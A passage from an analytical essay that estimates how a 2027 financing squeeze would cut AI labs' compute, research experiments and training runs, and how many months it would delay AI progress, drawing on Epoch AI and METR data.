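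OpenAI is the only frontier lab of the three, and its figure is two years old. Epoch AI derived it from press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and Epoch's own estimates for each released model. A share of about 10 percent is still the best starting point for a frontier lab, but the real share in 2026 could easily be half or twice that.

There is better evidence on how labs divide compute between research and customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion, about 40 percent of the total, on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

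Total spending has grown at about the same rate as the cost of training runs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### What a frozen budget would buy

A lab's compute is its spending multiplied by the compute it can buy per dollar. If spending grows 3.5 times a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49 times, compute grows 5.2 times. If spending stops growing, compute still grows 1.49 times a year. The table applies this rule to several rates of spending growth.

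| Yearly change in spending | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 0.7 times the start | 0.6 times |
| Frozen | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Doubles | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Triples, like OpenAI's | 4.5 | 20 |
| Grows 3.5 times, like the cost of training runs | 5.2 | 27 |
| Quadruples, like Anthropic's | 6.0 | 36 |

After two years, a lab with a frozen budget would have about a twelfth of the compute of a lab whose spending had grown 3.5-fold each year (3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25). Chip improvements wouldn't change this ratio, because both labs would benefit from them equally.

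The labs' planned growth for 2027 is below the past trend, so a freeze would leave a smaller shortfall than the table suggests. OpenAI will probably spend $90–100 billion on compute in 2027, about 1.9 times as much as in 2026. If its budget stayed at $50 billion, it would have a little over half the compute it had planned. Anthropic will probably spend $80–100 billion, which is 2 to 2.5 times its third-quarter rate. A one-year freeze would roughly halve either lab's compute relative to plan.

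A frozen budget might also buy less than 49 percent more compute in a year, because long contracts tie up most of a lab's compute budget and keep it from switching to better chips all at once. If a lab could move only a fifth of its spending to new chips that offered 49 percent more compute per dollar, its total compute would rise by about 10 percent. The gains from better chips are also uneven over time. In Epoch AI's data, compute per dollar hardly changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

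Changes in rents could raise or lower the result. Rents rose in the third quarter of 2026, when compute was scarce, but they would fall if a squeeze forced other companies to give up their chips. If rents fell 20 percent and chips improved at their usual rate, a lab with a frozen budget and no long contracts would get about 1.9 times as much compute. The leading labs could take advantage of this because, as Epoch AI notes, other companies use a lot of the world's AI compute.

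### Why a larger share works only once

A lab with a frozen research budget could keep its largest models on trend for a year by giving final runs more of its compute. For example, a lab that has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for final runs could move some of the other 90 to those runs.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute with a frozen budget | 100 | 149 | 222 |
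| Compute that final runs need to stay on trend | 10 | 52 | 272 |
| Share of research compute | 10% | 35% | 123% |
| Compute left for everything else | 90 | 97 | None |

In the first year, the lab raises the share from 10 to 35 percent. It still has slightly more compute for experiments than before, though far less than the 469 units it would have had if its budget had kept growing. In the second year, staying on trend would take more research compute than the lab has.

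In the second year, it could use all 222 units for final runs, but that would leave none for experiments. If it kept the share of compute for final runs at 35 percent, those runs would grow only as fast as its total compute, or about 49 percent a year.

How long a lab could keep this up depends heavily on its starting share. A lab that began at MiniMax's 22.6 percent would need to raise it to 79 percent in the first year, which would hardly be practical. To keep this up for two years, a lab would have to start at about 8 percent or less, and it would end with almost no compute for experiments. A lab that has been raising its share since 2024 has already used up some of this protection.

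The chips for a larger run already exist. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has compute equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 25 percent utilization, it could perform almost 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly six times the compute used to train Grok 4. A lab that could rent enough of it wouldn't have to wait for a new data center, and would need only the money for three months of chips that could otherwise be serving customers.

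### What would a lab cut?

Postponing a final run sounds like the obvious way to save money, but it wouldn't save much. If OpenAI spends $95 billion on compute in 2027, divides it roughly as Anthropic did in early 2026 and uses 10 percent of its research compute for final runs, its spending would look like this:

| Use | Spending in 2027 ($ billion) | What OpenAI would lose by cutting it |
|---|---|---|
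| Inference | 32 | Revenue, almost immediately |
| Experiments and other research | 57 | Improvements to later models |
| Final runs | 6 | The next model, or some of its quality |

If OpenAI's revenue grew by only 50 percent in 2027, it would need $52.5 billion more than planned. Canceling every final run would cover about an eighth of that. Experiments are the only part of research large enough for cuts to cover much of the shortfall, and even halving them would save only about $28 billion.

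OpenAI would save that money only if its contracts allowed it. Under a take-or-pay contract, it couldn't save cash by stopping research, but it could earn more by using the research chips for inference.

This could be valuable, judging by Anthropic's figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $16.4 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers, so it averaged more than $5 of revenue per dollar of inference. Extra inference would earn less per dollar if Anthropic had to cut its prices to sell it. But as long as customers were waiting, a lab short of cash would struggle to justify using those chips for experiments.

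In mid-2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If that continued into 2027, a lab short of financing would use much of the compute it had meant for research to serve customers instead.

If demand was weak, the lab would have little revenue, but it could use its spare chips for research for as long as it could pay the rent on them. A squeeze that began with disappointing sales might therefore reduce research less at first, though the lab would run out of money sooner.

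Better chips would ease the conflict a little. The world's total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the total compute of its chips grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The measure of agent capacity also includes memory and the connections between chips, which have improved faster. If the same difference applied to each dollar of spending, a frozen inference budget would support about 2.6 times as much agent work after a year, far less than a tenfold rise in demand would require.

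### How much research could a lab give up?

A lab would probably cut its largest experiments first. Small tests are cheap, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one, so labs also test promising ideas at greater scale before a final run. Without the larger tests, a lab would have to take more risks with the final run or stay with methods it already trusted.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, halving research compute with the same staff would slow software progress by about 27 percent. Tadepalli also argues that a lab whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to increase its research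 compute to match. Cuts to research compute may therefore slow progress more in 2027 than they would have a few years earlier, because AI can now propose and write more experiments than a lab has the compute to run.

A compute shortage can also lead to useful inventions. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute. Labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But they can test fewer of those ideas at scale, so they don't necessarily progress faster than a lab with more compute that also works on efficiency.

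A lab could save more by copying its competitors. If most of the cost of a new model is finding out what works, a company that learns this from someone else can avoid much of that cost. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. MiniMax's high share for final runs is consistent with this, although Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit the pattern. A squeezed frontier lab could do the same, within legal limits, but it would be giving up its attempt to lead.

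Some labs would put training ahead of revenue. *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, describes an expected shift from inference to training as AI comes closer to improving itself. A lab that expected a better model to be worth far more than this year's sales would rather lose customers than delay training. But only a lab with plenty of cash or a rich parent company could afford to do so. In 2027 Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably could, while OpenAI might have trouble if its revenue fell short of expectations.

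### Should the final run be late or small?

A lab that couldn't afford its planned run could delay it. At the recent rate of improvement, chips offer about 10 percent more compute per dollar after three months, and the lab may find better methods through experiments in the meantime. But it would have to keep selling an older model while its competitors released new ones.

A smaller training run produces a model sooner. Smaller models also usually cost less to operate, so the lab could serve more customers with the same chips. A lab short of money for both training and inference could therefore save on both by choosing a smaller model.

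OpenAI had historically increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT model, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. Companies were still building data centers, so more compute was available relative to the size of training runs, and Epoch AI expected the runs to start growing again. A smaller run in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a squeeze unless the lab was also cutting its total compute.

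### What labs have done when compute was scarce

Labs have more experience with shortages of chips than with shortages of money. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. OpenAI gave the model first to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and made others wait until it had more chips. A lab short of money would probably ration its models similarly, limiting free users first because they cost money to serve and pay nothing directly.

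Raising prices would reduce demand and bring in cash, but competition makes this difficult. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave could raise their prices in 2026, but Anthropic cut its prices. Nolan suggests it may have done so because competitors were charging less. A lab could raise prices more easily if its model was clearly better than the alternatives or its competitors were also short of money.

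Anthropic mostly responded by renting more compute. Its original contract with SpaceX covered both Colossus and Colossus 2, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is nearly three times the value of the original contract.

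Anthropic spent half its compute budget on short-term capacity in the third quarter. A lab with less cash couldn't have done that and would have had to turn away customers or take chips from its researchers.

Short-term rentals are also the easiest to stop. If the short-term chips cost twice as much as the others, they provided about a third of Anthropic's compute for half of the money, so giving them up would reduce compute by less than spending. But a lab that was using those chips to serve paying customers would have to move the customers to other chips, probably ones its researchers were using.

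Anthropic has software that can assign work to different kinds of chips at Amazon, Google and other suppliers. This makes it easier to move compute between customers and research as prices change. It also gives Anthropic some protection if one supplier reduces deliveries, which could happen because its largest suppliers also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that those companies could "prioritize their own compute needs."

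Investors can also persuade a lab to cut back before it runs out of cash. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while investors approved of Anthropic's restraint. It also found that the industry as a whole was buying too little compute to meet demand. A lab could therefore lose investors' support by spending heavily even while turning customers away.

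### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic would use the delay, which was unrelated to a lack of money, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

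Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion, so it could easily afford the run. It continued its smaller-scale research, where a lab short of cash would look for most of its savings. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, whereas a lab that needed money would want to sell its best model as soon as possible.

The delay probably saved Anthropic little money, because it still had to pay for most of its chips. It could use the chips to serve customers or run experiments until January, so a delayed run doesn't necessarily mean a lab is using less compute.

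Future delays may be harder to interpret, because a lab short of money would have a reason to call a delay a safety measure. Information about how labs use their compute would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic includes compute allocation among the figures it wants labs to publish and gives a snapshot of its own. If a lab delayed a run and also moved chips from research to customers, gave up short-term rentals and tried to renegotiate its contracts, it would probably be short of money. A shift away from research alone would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if labs agreed to slow down together.

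## How much would AI progress slow?

A financing squeeze that lasted through 2027 would probably set the most capable models back by less than three months that year. By the end of 2029, when fewer new data centers would open, the delay could be from one to seven months. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how far AI can improve itself without more chips.

### How compute improves AI

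A lab with more compute can train a larger model, run more experiments to find better methods, or let a finished model do more work on each answer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o1 and o3 as examples of the last approach. These models reason at length before they answer, so a hard question can take many times more compute than an easy one.

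Users would notice a compute shortage soonest if a lab limited how long its models could work on a problem, which it could do within days. Smaller training runs and canceled experiments would affect only later models.

Better algorithms can replace some compute. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the calculations, the lab's chips can in effect do twice as much training. Researchers therefore often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 37 times.

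At that rate, a lab with a frozen budget would still increase its effective compute 5.2-fold in a year, because chips also improve by about 49 percent a year (1.49 × 3.5). A lab that tripled its spending, as OpenAI has each year on average, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, would get a 16-fold increase. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a lab that cut its experiments couldn't count on the same 3.5-fold algorithmic improvement.

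### If doublings took twice as long

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Suppose doublings took 7.2 months for one year and then returned to the old pace.

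| Time from the start | Horizon on the current trend | Horizon after a slow first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 86 hours |
| 18 months | 864 hours | 272 hours |

After a year, models could complete tasks about two working weeks long, instead of seven. They would be six months behind, and would stay that far behind after doublings returned to their normal pace. In general, the delay is the length of the slowdown multiplied by the share of normal progress lost, so a year at three-quarters speed causes a three-month delay.

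A delay of a given length leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a six-month delay would leave the horizon about 45 percent shorter than planned, compared with about 70 percent at today's faster pace.

The delay is more reliable than the hours in the table. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift when models reach any given horizon by about four months, with or without a squeeze.

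Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't always equally hard to gain, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The best models passed that range long ago, so this probably has little effect on the example. The difficulty of tasks of several hundred hours is less certain, because METR has to estimate how long a task takes humans when nobody it tested has completed it.

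### What slower compute growth does to the trend

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how a compute shortage would affect time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a lab needs ever more experimental compute to keep up the same rate of progress. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through slower improvement in algorithms. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. (Growth here means growth in logarithms, so half of a 100-fold increase is a 10-fold increase.)

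The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 percent. The relationship was similar in both families but weakened somewhat for the largest models. For most of the models, the researchers inferred the horizon from other benchmarks instead of measuring it directly.

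The table applies their rule to METR's current doubling time. It assumes that spending normally triples each year and that compute per dollar improves by 49 percent.

| Change in compute spending for one year | Growth in compute | Doubling time | Months behind after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, as usual | 4.5 times | 3.6 months | 0 |
| Doubles | 3.0 times | 4.9 months | 3 |
| Rises by 42 percent | 2.1 times | 7.2 months | 6 |
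| Frozen | 1.5 times | 13.5 months | 9 |

Doublings would therefore take twice as long if spending rose by 42 percent instead of tripling. OpenAI already plans to nearly double its compute spending in 2027. If its budget were frozen instead, it would end the year about seven months behind that plan, or only about three months behind if its algorithms somehow kept improving at the usual rate.

A permanent slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress far more than a temporary one. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that models will be able to complete a one-month task half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate on the same task is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows.

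If extra compute becomes less useful as models grow, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models hint, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

Progress since then has made some of these dates look too late. On METR's current trend, public models would reach a time horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027, two years before the faster of the two projections. If the horizon took twice as long to double from now on, these models would still reach one month by mid-2028.

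The model fits earlier progress better than recent progress. With its main estimates and compute growth of 4.5 times a year, the doubling time should be about 6.3 months. That is close to METR's earlier figure of seven months but much longer than the recent figure of 3.6. OpenAI's spending hasn't grown fast enough to explain the difference, so something else must have sped up progress.

One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Labs used little compute for it at first, so they could expand it faster than their total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. It hadn't slowed by November 2026. If it did in 2027, people could easily mistake the end of this one-time gain for the effect of a squeeze.

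### Is AI making chips less important?

AI's help with research might also explain the faster progress. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

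If they are right, researchers must be getting much more done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute didn't grow any faster, so better algorithms had to supply all the additional progress. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She also assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally to research, so with the same compute, labor has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She puts today's figure at about ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

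A lab whose AI could multiply research labor this much would be partly protected from a chip shortage. But the doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered especially informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

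The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that change. Anthropic's acceleration looks similar and came about a year later, so Anthropic may have just expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case, its recent progress is weak evidence about whether AI can replace chips.

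OpenAI's record of pretraining loss raises the same problem. Loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the model's effective number of choices for the next piece of text fell by about 2 percent a year at first and 14 percent a year later.

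AI-assisted research could have caused this, but so could a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, the record would be evidence that compute is important. It would also mean that a lab can recover quickly after its training runs stop growing for a time, as long as its researchers keep working and the chips are available when it needs them.

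Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore make its models much more useful without changing their pretraining loss.

AI could also make chips less important by choosing better experiments. If this helped a lab learn twice as much from the same compute, the lab could keep up its research with half as many chips. But AI still has trouble deciding what is worth testing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models seem weaker at this kind of judgment than at coding. Epoch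 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### Why experiments may still limit progress

Better researchers, whether human or AI, still need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that METR overlooked this in its 80 percent figure. If Anthropic expanded its research compute as its staff became more productive, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute.

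The three models below give different weights to experimental compute. The first uses an estimate for OpenAI by Anson Ho and Whitfill, which Whitfill and colleagues cite. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, and Cotra's gives labor and compute equal weight. In each model, the weights on labor and compute add up to one. The last two columns describe a lab with about a twelfth of the research compute it would otherwise have had, as it might after two years with a frozen budget.

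| Model | Weight on compute | Slowdown with half the compute | Slowdown with a twelfth | Labor needed to offset a twelfth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.33 | 20% | 56% | 3.4 times |
| Greenblatt | 0.45 | 27% | 68% | 7.8 times |
| Cotra | 0.50 | 29% | 71% | 12 times |

The three models give nearly the same estimates for a modest compute shortage, but their estimates differ much more for a severe one. All three may underestimate the slowdown from a severe shortage, because in each model enough labor can make up for any loss of compute. In practice, researchers can't learn how a method works on a very large model without training a large model.

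Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings count against only the most extreme view, which is that extra research labor barely helps unless compute grows faster too. He finds it more plausible that compute will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would never discover them if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes that as a reason to expect still faster progress. Davidson gives the finding less weight because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

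Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that more compute lets a lab run both more AI agents doing research and more experiments at once. A lab that lost half its chips might have to halve both. As AI does more of the research, progress could therefore come to depend more on compute, even if each experiment teaches researchers more.

Whitfill and colleagues' version of their model with labor gives a rough idea of how much AI could reduce the damage. With their estimates, it becomes:

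horizon growth = 0.454 × (1.31 × compute growth + 0.64 × labor growth)

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year (all growth rates here are logarithmic). At that rate, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent, close to the 50 percent in the simpler model. But if AI raised effective research labor tenfold in a year, the same cut would slow it by only about 29 percent, and a year of slower compute growth would delay progress by about three and a half months instead of six. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that research labor would grow just as fast with fewer chips to run it.

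Even then, a squeeze would slow progress, because AI would also speed up research if financing remained plentiful. Progress might be faster than at any time in 2025 but slower than it would have been without the squeeze.

### Why a six-week pause costs only days

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

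A six-week pause slows progress little because researchers can use the chips for experiments in the meantime, and the eventual training run benefits from what they learn. In a financing squeeze, labs could lose the chips. A lab that misses a year of experiments starts the next year with worse algorithms, which also make its later experiments less productive.

The group has also estimated the effects of a waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new model for AI research, and of a 15 percent cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap.

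| Measure | Estimated median delay | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | About 1 year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

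The cap most closely resembles a long shortage of compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap would cut that research by about three-quarters. Such a cut takes effect immediately, as elifland and romeo (2026) note in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, while the benefits of a waiting period build up over time. The estimate for the cap is rough and isn't a median from the same kind of forecast as the others.

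A squeeze would probably slow AI progress less than the cap would. In the first year, research compute would grow more slowly at most labs, but few would cut it by three-quarters, and the labs with the most cash might not cut it at all. However, a squeeze could last longer than a policy intended to gain a year, and it would leave fewer chips for every purpose, including serving customers and safety research.

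These forecasts depend heavily on the AI Futures Project's own model, which predicts when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers based on how much effective compute that would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is hard to know what time horizon this ability corresponds to, or whether it corresponds to any finite one. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers today. If rapid self-improvement needs much more compute than they expect, a compute shortage would delay it longer.

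### 2027

A squeeze in 2027 would probably delay the most capable models by less than three months as of the end of the year, and possibly not at all. Lenders have already paid for most of the buildings due to open, and a lab with a frozen budget could keep its largest training runs growing on trend for about a year by giving them more of its research compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably wouldn't have to freeze theirs. If the leading lab increased its compute spending by half instead of doubling it, it would end up about one and a half to three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

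Individual labs could lose much more time. A year-long freeze would put OpenAI three to seven months behind its plan, but customers could switch to another company's models, and the best available model might arrive on time.

The main uncertainty is whether lenders would keep paying for chips. If they stopped, data centers could be finished but have no chips to run, which could reduce the compute available to every lab within months, including labs with enough cash to rent it.

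### 2028 and 2029

The delay would be larger in these years because the projects that developers didn't start in 2027 would otherwise have opened by then. In the earlier example of a one-year fall in construction starts, data-center capacity grows by 18 percent in 2029 instead of 49 percent. If compute per dollar grows 49 percent a year and the price per gigawatt rises 4 percent, compute per gigawatt grows by about 55 percent a year. Total compute would therefore grow 1.8-fold in 2029 instead of 2.3-fold.

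The squeeze would leave AI progress a little over three months behind in 2029 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, or just over one month behind if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year. The delay could reach about seven months if the squeeze also forced the leading labs to freeze their budgets for a year. It could be longer if the same lab suffered both losses, though labs would make up some of the delay once they could expand their training runs again.

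The largest uncertainty is how much AI can replace experiments. By 2029, AI may be doing most of the research at leading labs. If it needs few large experiments, the missing data centers would have little effect on progress. But the supply of chips may limit both how many AI researchers a lab can run and how many experiments it can do, in which case a shortage would slow almost everything the labs do.

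### After 2029

If lenders returned and compute grew at its old rate, the delay would stop growing and might shrink. The squeeze would then have moved each milestone back by a few months. If investors permanently decided that AI wasn't worth so much money, the delay would keep growing. With compute growth at half its previous rate and no help from AI-driven research, models would fall another six months behind every year, or two and a half years behind after five years.

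The greatest uncertainty is whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this more likely, but says it "could still go either way." If research could keep accelerating, a squeeze would mainly affect when that acceleration began. Otherwise, growth in compute would continue to determine how fast AI progressed, and investors' willingness to pay for it would matter just as much in the 2030s.
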